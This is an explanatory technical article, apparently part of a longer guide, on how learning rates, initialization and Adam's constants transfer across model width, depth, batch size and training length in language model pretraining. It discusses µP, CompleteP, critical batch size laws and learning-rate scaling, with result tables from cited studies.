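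A developer using the standard parameterization can lower its single learning rate to 0.000125, which fixes the hidden layers but makes the embeddings learn eight times too slowly. *Tensor Programs V* argues for this reason that a wide standard model should perform worse than a µP model, even with a carefully tuned learning rate.

The learning rate in a paper on µP is usually the base rate, which applies at the base width. The hidden weights have a different rate at other widths, so a µP rate and a standard rate are not directly comparable.

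### Tests across width

The best-known early test was the GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, introduced in the first section. The target model had width 4,096, and the small model had width 256 and the same depth. Tuning used 7% of the compute of one pretraining run, enough for about 12 full-length runs of the small model, which was 168 times smaller, or for many more short ones. The target reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a re-run with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter model across the evaluations.

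The paper reports two flaws in the comparison. The re-run mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions, and the µP model was trained in 32-bit arithmetic, after frequent divergences, while the baseline used 16-bit. The experiment also didn't include other learning rates on the large model, so it shows that the transferred settings were good but not that they were the best.

Lingle (2024) ran the missing sweeps in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*. The first set trained 24-layer models at three widths, each for 125,000 steps on about 33 billion tokens.

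| Width | Parameters | Standard: best learning rate | Standard: loss | µP: best base learning rate | µP: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.7 million | 0.0156 | 3.706 | 0.0156 | 3.695 |
| 512 | 75 million | 0.0078 | 2.961 | 0.0156 | 2.953 |
| 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 0.00024 | 2.574 | 0.0156 | 2.511 |

In the standard parameterization, the best learning rate halved when the model was made four times wider, then fell by a factor of 32 when it was made four times wider again. A power law fitted to the two smaller models would have predicted a best rate of 0.0039 for the largest. Lingle trained the largest model at that rate and got a loss of 2.90, about 0.33 above the best. Part of the contrast comes from other differences, since the standard models also had trainable biases and normalization gains and the usual √d scaling in attention.

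Lingle then trained models of 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters, each on 190 billion tokens. On a grid with fourfold spacing, all four had the same best base rate. On a finer grid, the best rate for the two larger models was twice as high, but using the smallest model's best rate at 10 billion parameters raised the loss by only 0.006.

In several of Lingle's variations, the best learning rate for the smallest model did not transfer to larger ones. The table shows how much higher the loss was at 1.2 billion parameters with the rate that was best at 4.7 million than with the best rate for the larger size.

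| Change to the µP baseline | Best base rate, small model | Best base rate, large model | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable gains in normalization layers | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.05 |
| Attention divided by √d | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.03 |

These penalties matter because lowering the loss by 0.05 takes a lot of extra compute. The attention failure is odd because Lingle kept d at 128 for all widths, so dividing by d instead of √d changes the result only by a constant factor. The failure went away with 32-bit arithmetic and an average over three random seeds, which suggests that rounding errors can disrupt transfer from very narrow models. To work around the weight decay problem, Lingle tuned the small model without weight decay and applied it only to the large one.

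Theory does not fully explain why transfer works as well as it does. The derivation assumes a finite number of steps as the width goes to infinity, a fixed dataset, and updates that line up completely with a layer's inputs, as they did in the first Adam step above. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that practical runs violate all three assumptions, and that the alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou published the first formal proof of transfer across width in 2026, and it covers only linear networks.

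Kalra and Barkeshli tested which of µP's changes matter, starting from a standard parameterization whose single learning rate already falls as 1/n. They tried all 16 combinations of its four remaining differences from µP: the embedding learning rate, the normalization-layer learning rate, the initial variance of the output layer, and the attention scale. Giving the standard model a constant embedding learning rate removed its training instabilities and made its transfer about as good as µP's, while lowering that rate in µP brought the instabilities back. Each of the other three changes contributed little. Lingle likewise found that µP models with the standard output initialization kept the same best learning rate at all three widths. Kalra and Barkeshli attribute the small effect of output initialization to warmup, which gives the network time to settle before the learning rate peaks.

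Although the theory requires the 1/n² rule for the output layer, the rule seems to matter much less in practice than the constant embedding rate. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that under µP, the loss curve around the best learning rate gets flatter as width grows, relative to the loss that training could still remove. A small error in the transferred rate therefore matters less in a larger model, which fits Lourie and colleagues' suspicion that large models are less sensitive to their settings.

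µP can keep the best learning rate stable across model sizes and still give a worse loss than the default setup. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested µP on models that predict user behavior, with about 10 to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate stayed within a factor of 2 under µP and moved by a factor of 5 under the default setup, but the default had the lower loss at every size. Every µP variant in the study showed the same pattern. These were not language models, but the result is a reason to compare losses as well as learning rates before adopting µP.

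A learning rate may transfer less well if it is tuned on a very small model, because the theory holds only for sufficiently wide networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned the learning rate at several sizes and used each result on a model with 483 million parameters. The rate from a 58-million-parameter model made the loss slightly worse, while the rate from a 136-million-parameter model made it virtually no worse.

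### Adding layers

µP's width rules say nothing about the number of layers. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) found that µP alone does not carry the learning rate across depth, and that it does so when each block's output is divided by √L. Later work generalizes this to

h ← h + L^(−α) · F(h)

where h is the vector, F is one block, and α is an exponent between 1/2 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the loss law). The standard parameterization has no multiplier, which amounts to α = 0.

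The lower limit on α comes from initialization. At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are random and uncorrelated, so their variances add. Each of the L blocks contributes a variance proportional to L^(−2α), so the total is proportional to L^(1−2α), which stays bounded as L grows only if α is at least 1/2. If α is above 1, the blocks themselves would have to grow with depth to have any effect.

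Updates behave differently from random weights, because the gradients of different layers are strongly correlated. The changes that the L blocks make to h therefore add up in proportion to L instead of √L. Each block's change is proportional to L^(−α) · η · n, so the total is proportional to L^(1−α) · η · n. Keeping this constant gives the learning rate for the hidden weights:

η = η_base · n^(−1) · L^(α−1)

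Here η_base is the base learning rate, and n and L are measured relative to the base model. The embeddings and the output layer need no such depth correction, since there is only one of each (*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, 2026).

Most attention has gone to two values of α, 1/2 and 1. Depth-µP uses α = 1/2, so making a model four times deeper halves both the block multiplier and the hidden learning rate. CompleteP uses α = 1, so the same change divides the multiplier by four and leaves the learning rate unchanged. The product of the multiplier and the learning rate falls by a factor of four in both cases, so to a first approximation one step changes the model's output by the same amount under either method.

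The difference appears in the second-order terms. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, the paper that introduced CompleteP, explain it with a block that has two weights, F(h) = W₂W₁h. If a step changes both weights, the block's output changes by

L^(−α) · (W₂·ΔW₁ + W₁·ΔW₂ + ΔW₁·ΔW₂) · h

The weight changes are proportional to L^(α−1), so the first two terms are proportional to 1/L and the last to L^(α−2). The last term is therefore smaller by a factor of L^(1−α). With α = 1/2 and 100 layers, that factor is 10, and it grows with depth. As it grows, the block increasingly behaves as if it were linear in its weights, which is called lazy learning. With α = 1, the terms keep the same proportions at every depth. Dey and colleagues argue that the best settings of a shallow model depend on both the first two terms and the last, and should therefore carry over to a deep model only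 when α = 1.

This argument applies to transformer blocks because they have several layers of weights. A block with only one weight matrix has no second-order term of this kind. Lingle also cited the multiple layers in transformer blocks as the reason for not using Depth-µP, which was derived for blocks with a single linear layer.

Dey and colleagues tested the rule on models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and the best initialization scale both stayed the same across depths only with α = 1. They changed with depth in the standard parameterization, in µP and with α = 1/2. The initialization result is useful because *Tensor Programs V* had found that the best initialization scale did not transfer well across depth. In a second test, Dey and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, with tuned weight decay and larger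 batches for larger runs. The loss was then much less sensitive to the learning rate, though α = 1 still did best.

They also compared different shapes of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. All the runs used a learning rate tuned on a two-layer model.

| Model shape | µP, no depth rule | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | Compute saved by α = 1 against µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
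| Width 832, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

With α = 1, a model whose width was only about 12 times its depth came within 1% of the best loss. Under µP, the ratio had to be at least 39 to do the same. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a ratio of about 100 worked well, and many developers still use it. But they trained their deep models in the standard parameterization, with settings that get worse as depth increases, so they probably underestimated how well deep models can do.

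### The disagreement over α = 1/2

In the table above, α = 1/2 did worse than no depth rule. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues built on CompleteP in December 2025, their version, Complete(d)P, transferred the learning rate across depth with both α = 1/2 and α = 1. They used three random seeds for each setting. In the largest model, α = 1/2 had a slightly lower loss than α = 1.

Unlike Dey and colleagues, Mlodozeniec and colleagues normalized the queries and keys in attention, which makes training more stable. When they removed this normalization, transfer still did not break down.

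Mlodozeniec and colleagues suspect a mistake with ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. A block multiplier of L^(−α) shrinks the gradients of the hidden weights by the same factor, and a width of n shrinks them by a further 1/n. If ε does not shrink with them, it eventually dominates the denominator and the updates become too small. The correct scaling of ε differs between parts of the network. The code that Dey and colleagues released applied one ε to all the weights, including the embeddings, against their own recommendation. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code and the ε rules in their paper, and thanked Mlodozeniec and colleagues for finding the errors.

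This may not explain the whole difference. Dey and colleagues list ε = 10⁻¹⁶ for their experiments and note that a small enough ε gives consistent training without exact scaling. Scaling such a small number by the wrong factor should have little effect unless the gradients are also close to 10⁻¹⁶. Neither paper reports runs with α = 1/2 that differ only in the treatment of ε. The depth sweeps at width 256 also lasted only 1,144 steps, and narrow models in short runs may be a poor guide. This is a guess, though it fits Mlodozeniec and colleagues' finding that transfer from small models is worse.

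Work in 2026 mostly favors α = 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) finds that the right depth rule depends on how many transformations a block contains. In its GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate stayed stable as depth increased under CompleteP's scaling but shifted under Depth-µP's. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives CompleteP's depth rule from a condition on the size of weight matrices, without the lazy-learning argument.

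However, the *Spectral Condition* runs used Muon for the hidden weights, so they are only indirect evidence about AdamW. The optimizer can matter a lot. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), which uses a third optimizer, the best learning rate stayed at about 0.25 regardless of the depth scaling. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), α = 1 gave a consistently lower loss than the standard parameterization from 3 to 192 layers, although the standard parameterization's best learning rate moved less with depth than with width.

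For AdamW, α = 1 is the safer choice for now, since it transferred in both groups' experiments. The evidence against α = 1/2 is mostly one group's runs and a theoretical argument for an effect whose size in practice is uncertain.

The table gives Complete(d)P's width and depth rules for a model made eight times wider and four times deeper, which gives it 256 times as many hidden weights. Each entry multiplies the base model's value.

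| Setting | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each block's output | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Initial variance, hidden weights | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Initial variance, output layer | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Learning rate, embeddings | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Learning rate, biases and normalization gains in blocks | 1/2 | 1 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| ε, hidden weights | 1/16 | 1/32 |
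| ε, query and key normalization | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ε, embeddings | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| ε, output layer | 1 | 1 |

The ε for query and key normalization does not depend on width because all the attention heads share those weights. A wider model usually has more heads, so each shared weight receives gradients from more heads, which cancels the shrinking of gradients with width. Weight decay must also scale with width so that the learning rate times the weight decay does not shrink in wide models.

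Mistakes are easy to make with so many factors. The usual safeguard is a coordinate check, in which a developer trains models of several widths or depths for a few steps and measures how much the activations (the numbers passing through the layers) change. The changes should be about the same at every size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that using the wrong ε for the embeddings alone made a thorough version of this check fail.

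### What µP does not cover

The rules in this section depend on width and depth but not on the batch size B or the number of training tokens D, so µP does not predict how the learning rate should change with B or D. In the hundredfold scale-up from the first section, the model becomes 3.2 times wider at the same depth, so µP divides the hidden learning rate by 3.2. The run also has ten times as many tokens, with a larger batch, more steps or both, and µP does not adjust the learning rate for that.

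Lingle's large experiment is strong evidence that the best base learning rate transfers across width when run length is fixed. However, developers usually shorten the small runs as well as shrinking the models, and the experiment did not test this. All four models trained on the same 190 billion tokens with the same batch size. That is 19 tokens per parameter for the 10-billion-parameter model, a normal amount, but about 95,000 for the 2-million-parameter model. Lingle also found that the best base rate transferred across width with batches four times larger and four times smaller, but doubled the learning rate for the larger batch and halved it for the smaller one, following a separate rule for batch size.

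*Tensor Programs V* tested transfer across batch size and training length on two-layer transformers trained on a small text collection. It recommended at least 5,000 steps and a batch size of at least 32 for the small runs. Complete(d)P adds separate factors for batch size and training length.

There is also evidence that µP's width rule holds less well later in a run. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds that the alignment between updates and inputs breaks down quickly, which can happen when the batch is large relative to the width. With ordinary weight decay, the learning rate then transfers poorly in longer runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise summarizes recent research as showing that µP's transferred learning rates work mainly early in training, and that keeping them useful for longer requires changes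 to weight decay.

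## Batch size and the number of steps

After choosing a model size N and a token budget D, a developer still has to choose a batch size B. The number of steps is S = D/B, so 100 billion tokens give 100,000 steps at 1 million tokens per batch and about 3,000 steps at 32 million. The compute is the same either way, but with enough chips the run with fewer steps finishes much sooner. Larger batches keep helping until the model needs many more tokens to reach the same loss.

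Shuai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size*, trained models on 100 billion tokens with batches of 1 million to 32 million tokens. After the same number of steps, larger batches had lower loss. After the same number of tokens, a 4-million-token batch could match a 1-million-token one with a higher learning rate, but the largest batches did worse because they took too few steps.

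### The critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this tradeoff. It starts from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate η times the gradient. Take a single weight whose true gradient is g, and suppose that gradients from single examples scatter around g with variance σ². Averaging over a batch of B examples cuts the variance to σ²/B. If h is the curvature of the loss, one step lowers the loss on average by

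ηg² − ½hη²(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best possible η, the step lowers the loss by

(g²/2h) / (1 + Bₙ/B), where Bₙ = σ²/g²

Here g²/2h is the decrease in loss a step would give if the gradient had no noise, and Bₙ is the gradient noise scale. The same formula holds for a whole network, with sums over all the weights, adjusted for curvature.

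It therefore takes 1 + Bₙ/B steps of batch size B to match one noise-free step, and those steps use B + Bₙ examples. Suppose a run would need Smin noise-free steps, and the noise scale stays near a typical value Bcrit. Then

S = Smin · (1 + Bcrit/B)

D = Smin · (B + Bcrit) = Dmin · (1 + B/Bcrit), where Dmin = Smin · Bcrit

Multiplying the two excesses gives the critical-batch-size curve:

(S/Smin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = (Bcrit/B) · (B/Bcrit) = 1

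Smin is the number of steps the run needs even with an enormous batch, and Dmin is the number of tokens it needs even with a tiny batch. At B = Bcrit, both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and tokens.

| Batch size / Bcrit | Tokens / Dmin | Steps / Smin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps and uses few extra tokens when the batch is well below the critical size, but well above that size it saves hardly any steps and nearly doubles the tokens.

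The derivation covers only one step at a time and assumes the learning rate is always ideal. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge its "many unfounded assumptions". But when they trained models at many batch sizes on tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2, the curve fitted most of the results well. Critical batch sizes ranged from a few dozen images for a small autoencoder to about 3 million game frames for a one-against-one Dota agent. The noise scale, which a developer can measure during a single run, predicted these sizes only to within about a factor of ten.

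The noise scale also rises during training, because g shrinks as the loss falls while σ changes less. In a small language model, the critical batch size went from about 700 tokens early in training to about 100,000 later. This is a reason to enlarge the batch partway through, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. The predicted gain is small. It was a saving of about 4% for an image classifier whose critical batch size grew with the square root of the step count, though the measured benefit looked somewhat larger.

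McCandlish and colleagues found that language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues built on this in 2020 by measuring the critical batch size on small runs and fitting it as a power law in the loss, in which a lower target loss allows a larger batch. They used this relationship to correct the model-size exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

### What the critical batch size depends on

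Later work suggests that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They varied model size and token count separately.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Fitted critical batch size |
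|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens together | Tokens per parameter | N^0.47 |
| Parameters | 3.07 billion tokens | N^0.087 |
| Tokens | 302 million parameters | D^0.47 |

Making the model eight times larger therefore raises the critical batch size by a factor of 2.7 if the number of training tokens grows with it, but by a factor of only 1.2 if it doesn't. Whether the extra parameters came from width or depth made no difference.

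Zhang and colleagues explain the weak effect of model size with the theory behind µP. As a network gets wider, its training path approaches a limit, so beyond some width, further widening should not change how the network responds to batch size. To explain the effect of data, they prove that in linear regression trained with SGD, the critical batch size grows as a power of D when noise is the main source of error.

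Measuring these quantities is awkward when the learning rate decays. The schedule needs the number of steps in advance, but the number of steps is what the experiment is meant to find. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem with a constant learning rate and a running average of the weights, so that they could stop a run at any point. Bergsma and colleagues kept the usual decay and used a three-step method:

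1. For each batch size, train the same model on several different token counts, each with its own full schedule, and fit L(D) = E_N + c/D^β to the final losses.
2. Choose a target loss L̂ and solve each fitted curve for the tokens needed to reach it, D = (c/(L̂ − E_N))^(1/β).
3. Fit the critical-batch-size curve to the resulting pairs of D and S = D/B. This gives Dmin and Smin, and Bcrit is Dmin/Smin.

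Each curve needs at least three token counts and is reliable only for target losses between the measured points. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model the full procedure took too much compute, so the estimate came from two runs that happened to end at almost the same loss. One used 2,016 sequences per batch and 23 tokens per parameter, and ended at 2.1688. The other used 4,032 sequences and 30 tokens per parameter, and ended at 2.1695. Doubling the batch size therefore took 30% more tokens and 35% fewer steps, which puts the critical batch size at about 4,600 sequences, or 9.4 million tokens.

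Across about 400 models, Bergsma and colleagues fitted

Bcrit ≈ 0.047 · Dmin^0.462

in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Zhang and colleagues had defined the critical size as the batch that needs 20% extra tokens instead of 100%, so their figures have to be multiplied by five before comparison. After that, the two laws differ by 19% in the constant and hardly at all in the exponent. The groups used different data, schedules, context lengths and weight decay, so the agreement is fairly strong evidence. The exponent is not settled to two digits, however. Refitting to all of Bergsma's points, including the larger runs, gave about 0.49 to 0.53.

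The link Kaplan found between critical batch size and loss now looks like a side effect of critical batch size depending on D, the number of training tokens. If tokens per parameter stay fixed, the loss above its floor falls as a power of D, so a critical batch size that depends on D also seems to follow the loss. Bergsma and colleagues found that runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters fell on separate, roughly parallel lines of critical batch size against loss. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly, but the small one can use larger batches because it trains on more tokens.

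In the worked example from the first section, this law gives a critical batch size of about 5.5 million tokens for the 20-billion-token run and 16 million for the 200-billion-token run. The small run's batch of 0.5 million tokens therefore requires roughly 9% extra tokens. The large run would need a batch ten times as large to keep the same 40,000 steps, and would then require about 31% extra tokens.

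A result from outside the study is consistent with the law. Google's language model BERT trained on 85 billion tokens, for which the law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. Earlier experiments by the developers of LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, showed no speedup on BERT when the batch size rose from about 8 million tokens to 17 million.

Bergsma and colleagues estimate training time as compute divided by batch size. By this estimate, small models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter can be the best choice when speed matters, because their larger D permits a larger batch. In their large-batch runs, a 266-million-parameter model at 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model at 20 on both compute and time. If extra chips could fully absorb a larger model, time would depend only on the number of steps, and large models trained on few tokens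 would be fastest instead. Real hardware falls between these two assumptions.

### Why the best batch is not one

AdamW runs don't always need fewer tokens with a smaller batch, although the curve D = Dmin · (1 + B/Bcrit) implies that they do and that the most token-efficient batch is a single example. The table shows the losses that Bergsma and colleagues got from a 610-million-parameter model trained on 12.1 billion tokens, with weight decay tuned separately for each batch size.

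| Sequences per batch | Tokens per batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.13 million | 2.579 |
| 126 | 0.26 million | 2.565 |
| 252 | 0.52 million | 2.563 |
| 504 | 1.0 million | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.1 million | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 4.1 million | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 16.5 million | 2.891 |

The loss is lowest at 252 sequences and rises on both sides. The rise at small batches is only 0.016, but that is about five times the variation between random seeds, and the pattern was consistent. For this token count, the fitted laws give a best batch size of about 220 sequences and a critical batch size of about 2,100. A developer who wants to finish training sooner can therefore raise the batch size to almost ten times the best value before reaching the critical one.

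Bergsma and colleagues are unsure why small batches do worse. They kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, and suggest that Adam's averaging constants may need retuning at small batches. Porian and colleagues did retune them, but even with a higher β₂ their best batches were still tens of thousands of tokens, so the constants are probably not the whole explanation.

One repair is to change the curve. Von Rütte and colleagues proposed in 2026 to raise both ratios to a power before subtracting 1:

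((S/Smin)^a − 1)((B/Bmin)^a − 1) = 1

The tokens used, B × S, are then lowest when both powers equal 2, so the best batch size is 2^(1/a) × Bmin rather than Bmin.

### A loss law with separate terms for batch and steps

Schaipp takes a different route and puts the batch into the loss law itself, replacing the Chinchilla law's data term with one term for batch size and another for steps:

L = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

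The lower-case letters and the exponents are fitted constants. The batch term does not contain S, so in this law a batch that is too small adds loss that more steps cannot remove. But in the critical-batch-size curve, gradient noise only increases the number of steps needed.

The best batch for a given D follows from substituting S = D/B. The two terms become

b · B^(−β) + c · D^(−γ) · B^γ

Enlarging the batch lowers the first part and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives b·β·B^(−β−1) = c·γ·D^(−γ)·B^(γ−1), and therefore

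B* = (βb/γc)^(1/(β+γ)) · D^(γ/(β+γ))

Schaipp writes this optimal batch size, which does not depend on N, as M*. Substituting M* into the law combines its two terms into one proportional to D^(−βγ/(β+γ)). A run at the optimal batch size therefore follows a Chinchilla-type law, and a run at any other batch size has a higher loss than that law predicts.

The form resembles a theoretical result. In 2026, Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues proved a convergence bound for a simplified family of optimizers. At the best learning rate, and under a condition on the shape of the loss, the gap to the lowest possible loss is at most a constant times

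1/√B + 1/√S

With S = D/B this becomes 1/√B + √(B/D), which is smallest at B = √D. This is the three-term law with β = γ = 1/2, where the exponent γ/(β+γ) is also 1/2. The bound does not reliably predict the constant in front of √D, and the batch size that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the loss.

Schaipp fitted the law to a public set of AdamW runs by Li and colleagues, which covers models from 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters. The fit gave β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182. Both are far below 1/2, but because they are close to each other, the best batch size grows as D^0.566, which is close to the square root. In the worked example, the formula gives about 450,000 tokens per batch for the 20-billion-token run and about 1.7 million for the 200-billion-token run. These values are close to the row of the first section's table where the batch grows 3.2-fold and the run takes 125,000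 steps.

The three-term law can be fitted with fewer runs. Li and colleagues swept 5 to 10 batch sizes for each pair of N and D and fitted a power law to only the best one from each sweep. The three-term law is also fitted to the results from the other batch sizes. To test whether this reduces the number of runs needed, Schaipp discarded most of the sweep and refitted both laws. The last two columns give each fitted law's prediction for 200 billion tokens.

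| Batch sizes kept per (N, D) | Runs | Three-term law: exponent | Power law through the winners: exponent | Three-term law: best batch at 200B tokens | Power law: best batch at 200B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.566 | 0.468 | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 102 | 0.580 | 0.455 | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 2 | 68 | 0.555 | 0.210 | 1.6 million | 0.7 million |
| 1 | 34 | 0.475 | 0.514 | 1.4 million | 2.3 million |

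Li and colleagues' law has an exponent of 0.571 and gives 1.6 million. Its fit included the largest token budgets, which Schaipp held back for testing. Using only two batch sizes per pair, or 28% of the runs in the table, gives nearly the same answer. Even this smaller set requires many training runs, because each run in the table is the best from a learning-rate sweep. The full set took about 3,000 runs, including the sweeps.

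The three-term law is much less trustworthy as a replacement for the Chinchilla law. Its fit puts the irreducible loss E at about zero, which cannot be right because text is partly unpredictable. The fit also implies a very different split between N and D from a direct Chinchilla fit to the same data.

Other studies give different estimates of how fast the best batch size grows. Bergsma and colleagues found that it grows as D^0.383, while DeepSeek's law, which Schaipp converts from compute to tokens, gives D^0.688. Fitting the three-term law to a second set of runs, from the OpenEuroLLM project, gives an exponent of about 0.69. With these exponents, training on ten times the tokens multiplies the best batch size by 2.4 to 4.9. Shuai and colleagues found much slower growth, C^0.102 or roughly D^0.19, but their frontier included only batches of at least 0.5 million tokens, so they could not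 have found a smaller optimum.

Over a tenfold increase in D, this disagreement matters little. Schaipp estimates that the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span about a factor of four, so being off by less than a factor of two in either direction is usually fine. Over a thousandfold increase, the batch sizes predicted by these exponents would differ by a factor of about eight.

### Changing the learning rate with the batch size

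The learning rate usually has to change with the batch size. The older advice is to scale them in proportion, because in SGD, if the gradient barely changes over k steps with batch size B and learning rate η, those steps add up to one step on all kB tokens with learning rate kη. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) supports the same rule. For a fixed training set, the noise in SGD depends on the ratio η/B, so keeping the ratio constant keeps the noise constant.

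AdamW needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its recent size. Malladi and colleagues derived one for Adam in 2022 by treating training as a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with a steady drift and random noise. Two runs with different batch sizes should end in about the same place if both approximate the same path. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended the argument to AdamW's weight decay.

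Suppose that each gradient is a fixed g plus random noise of size σ, where σ is proportional to 1/√B. At small batch sizes the noise is much larger than g, so the optimizer's denominator √v̂ is roughly σ. One step then changes the weight θ by

−η·g/σ − η·e − ηλθ

where e is a random number of size about 1. Over k steps, the drift adds up to kη·g/σ, the random movement has a variance of kη², and weight decay shrinks the weight by a fraction of about kηλ.

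Now make the batch κ times larger, which divides σ by √κ. Dividing the drift by the variance leaves g/(ησ), and this stays constant only if η grows by √κ. Keeping the variance kη² constant then requires k to fall by κ, and keeping kηλ constant requires λ to grow by √κ:

η′ = √κ · η

k′ = k/κ

λ′ = √κ · λ

Equation 2 of the 2025 paper gives k′ = κk, which must be a mistake. Its derivation requires kη² to stay constant, so k′ should be k/κ, which is also the only value that leaves the token count unchanged.

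The table shows what happens over the same number of tokens when the batch becomes four times larger and the steps four times fewer.

| New learning rate | Drift | Variance of random movement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5× | 0.25× |
| Doubled (square-root rule) | 1× | 1× |
| Quadrupled (linear rule) | 2× | 4× |

Lingle followed the square-root rule, doubling the learning rate when the batch size quadrupled. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam and the similar optimizer RMSProp grew as B to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, before leveling off. They suggest that exponents above 0.5 appear because v averages over so many steps that it lags behind changes in the noise.

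The full rule therefore also adjusts Adam's averaging constants. Mlodozeniec and colleagues multiply 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ, so that the averages cover the same number of tokens, and divide ε by √κ. For a batch four times larger, β₁ = 0.9 becomes 0.6. For a batch ten times larger, it reaches zero and cannot go lower, so the rule is unlikely to hold for very large increases in batch size from the usual defaults.

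The rule also assumes that noise dominates every gradient, and this stops being true near the critical batch size. Shuai and colleagues give a formula for what happens next, based on treating an Adam step as the sign of the gradient:

η_best = 2·η_max / (√(Bₙ/B) + √(B/Bₙ))

The best learning rate grows as √B when the batch size B is far below the noise scale Bₙ. It peaks at B = Bₙ and then declines, so at four times the noise scale it is 20% below its peak. Bergsma and colleagues also saw the best learning rate fall once the batch exceeded the critical size. For smaller batches, they prefer to keep the learning rate fixed and raise weight decay in proportion to B. The product ηλ then grows in proportion to B, which keeps the AdamW timescale B/(ηλD) constant.

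## Learning rate as the training run gets longer

µP adjusts the learning rate for the size of the model, and the square-root rule adjusts it for the batch size. Neither covers a run that keeps the same model and batch and simply uses more tokens. The groups that have measured this case agree that the best peak learning rate falls as the run gets longer. They disagree about how fast. For a run 100 times longer, their estimates range from about 3 times lower to 10 times lower.

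### Measuring the trend at a fixed batch size

*Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual point of comparison for later work. It reports more than 250 training runs with six GPT-3-style models on RefinedWeb text. Every run in the main experiments used a batch of about 0.5 million tokens, a weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate. The shortest runs covered 25 billion tokens in about 48,000 steps, and the longest covered 800 billion tokens in about 1.5 million steps.

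For each model and token budget, they started from the learning rate that OpenAI used for a GPT-3 model of that size and tried multiples of it, typically from a quarter to four times. For the smaller models, they then added runs on either side of the best rate. They fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. For each model, they then fitted a power law in the token count D to the best rates.

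| Parameters | Token budgets | Tokens per parameter | Exponent on D | Fall in best rate when D doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 25 to 800 billion | 500 to 16,000 | −0.70 | 39% |
| 125 million | 25 to 800 billion | 200 to 6,400 | −0.65 | 36% |
| 350 million | 25 to 400 billion | 71 to 1,140 | −0.38 | 23% |
| 760 million | 25 to 200 billion | 33 to 260 | −0.32 | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 25 to 200 billion | 19 to 150 | −0.32 | 20% |
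| 2.7 billion | 25 to 100 billion | 9 to 37 | −0.42 | 25% |

On the smallest model, the best learning rate fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00021 at 400 billion, about seven times lower for 16 times the tokens. The trend is much steeper for the two smallest models, but they also trained on far more tokens per parameter than usual, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from model size and how much from overtraining. The value for the largest model is less certain than the others because it comes from the shortest range of training lengths and the coarse grid of learning rates.

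Random variation is too small to explain the differences between models. Three random seeds for the 350-million-parameter model gave best learning rates within about 6% of each other. Refitting that model's exponent 1,000 times, leaving out a random fifth of the runs each time, changed it by only about 0.008.

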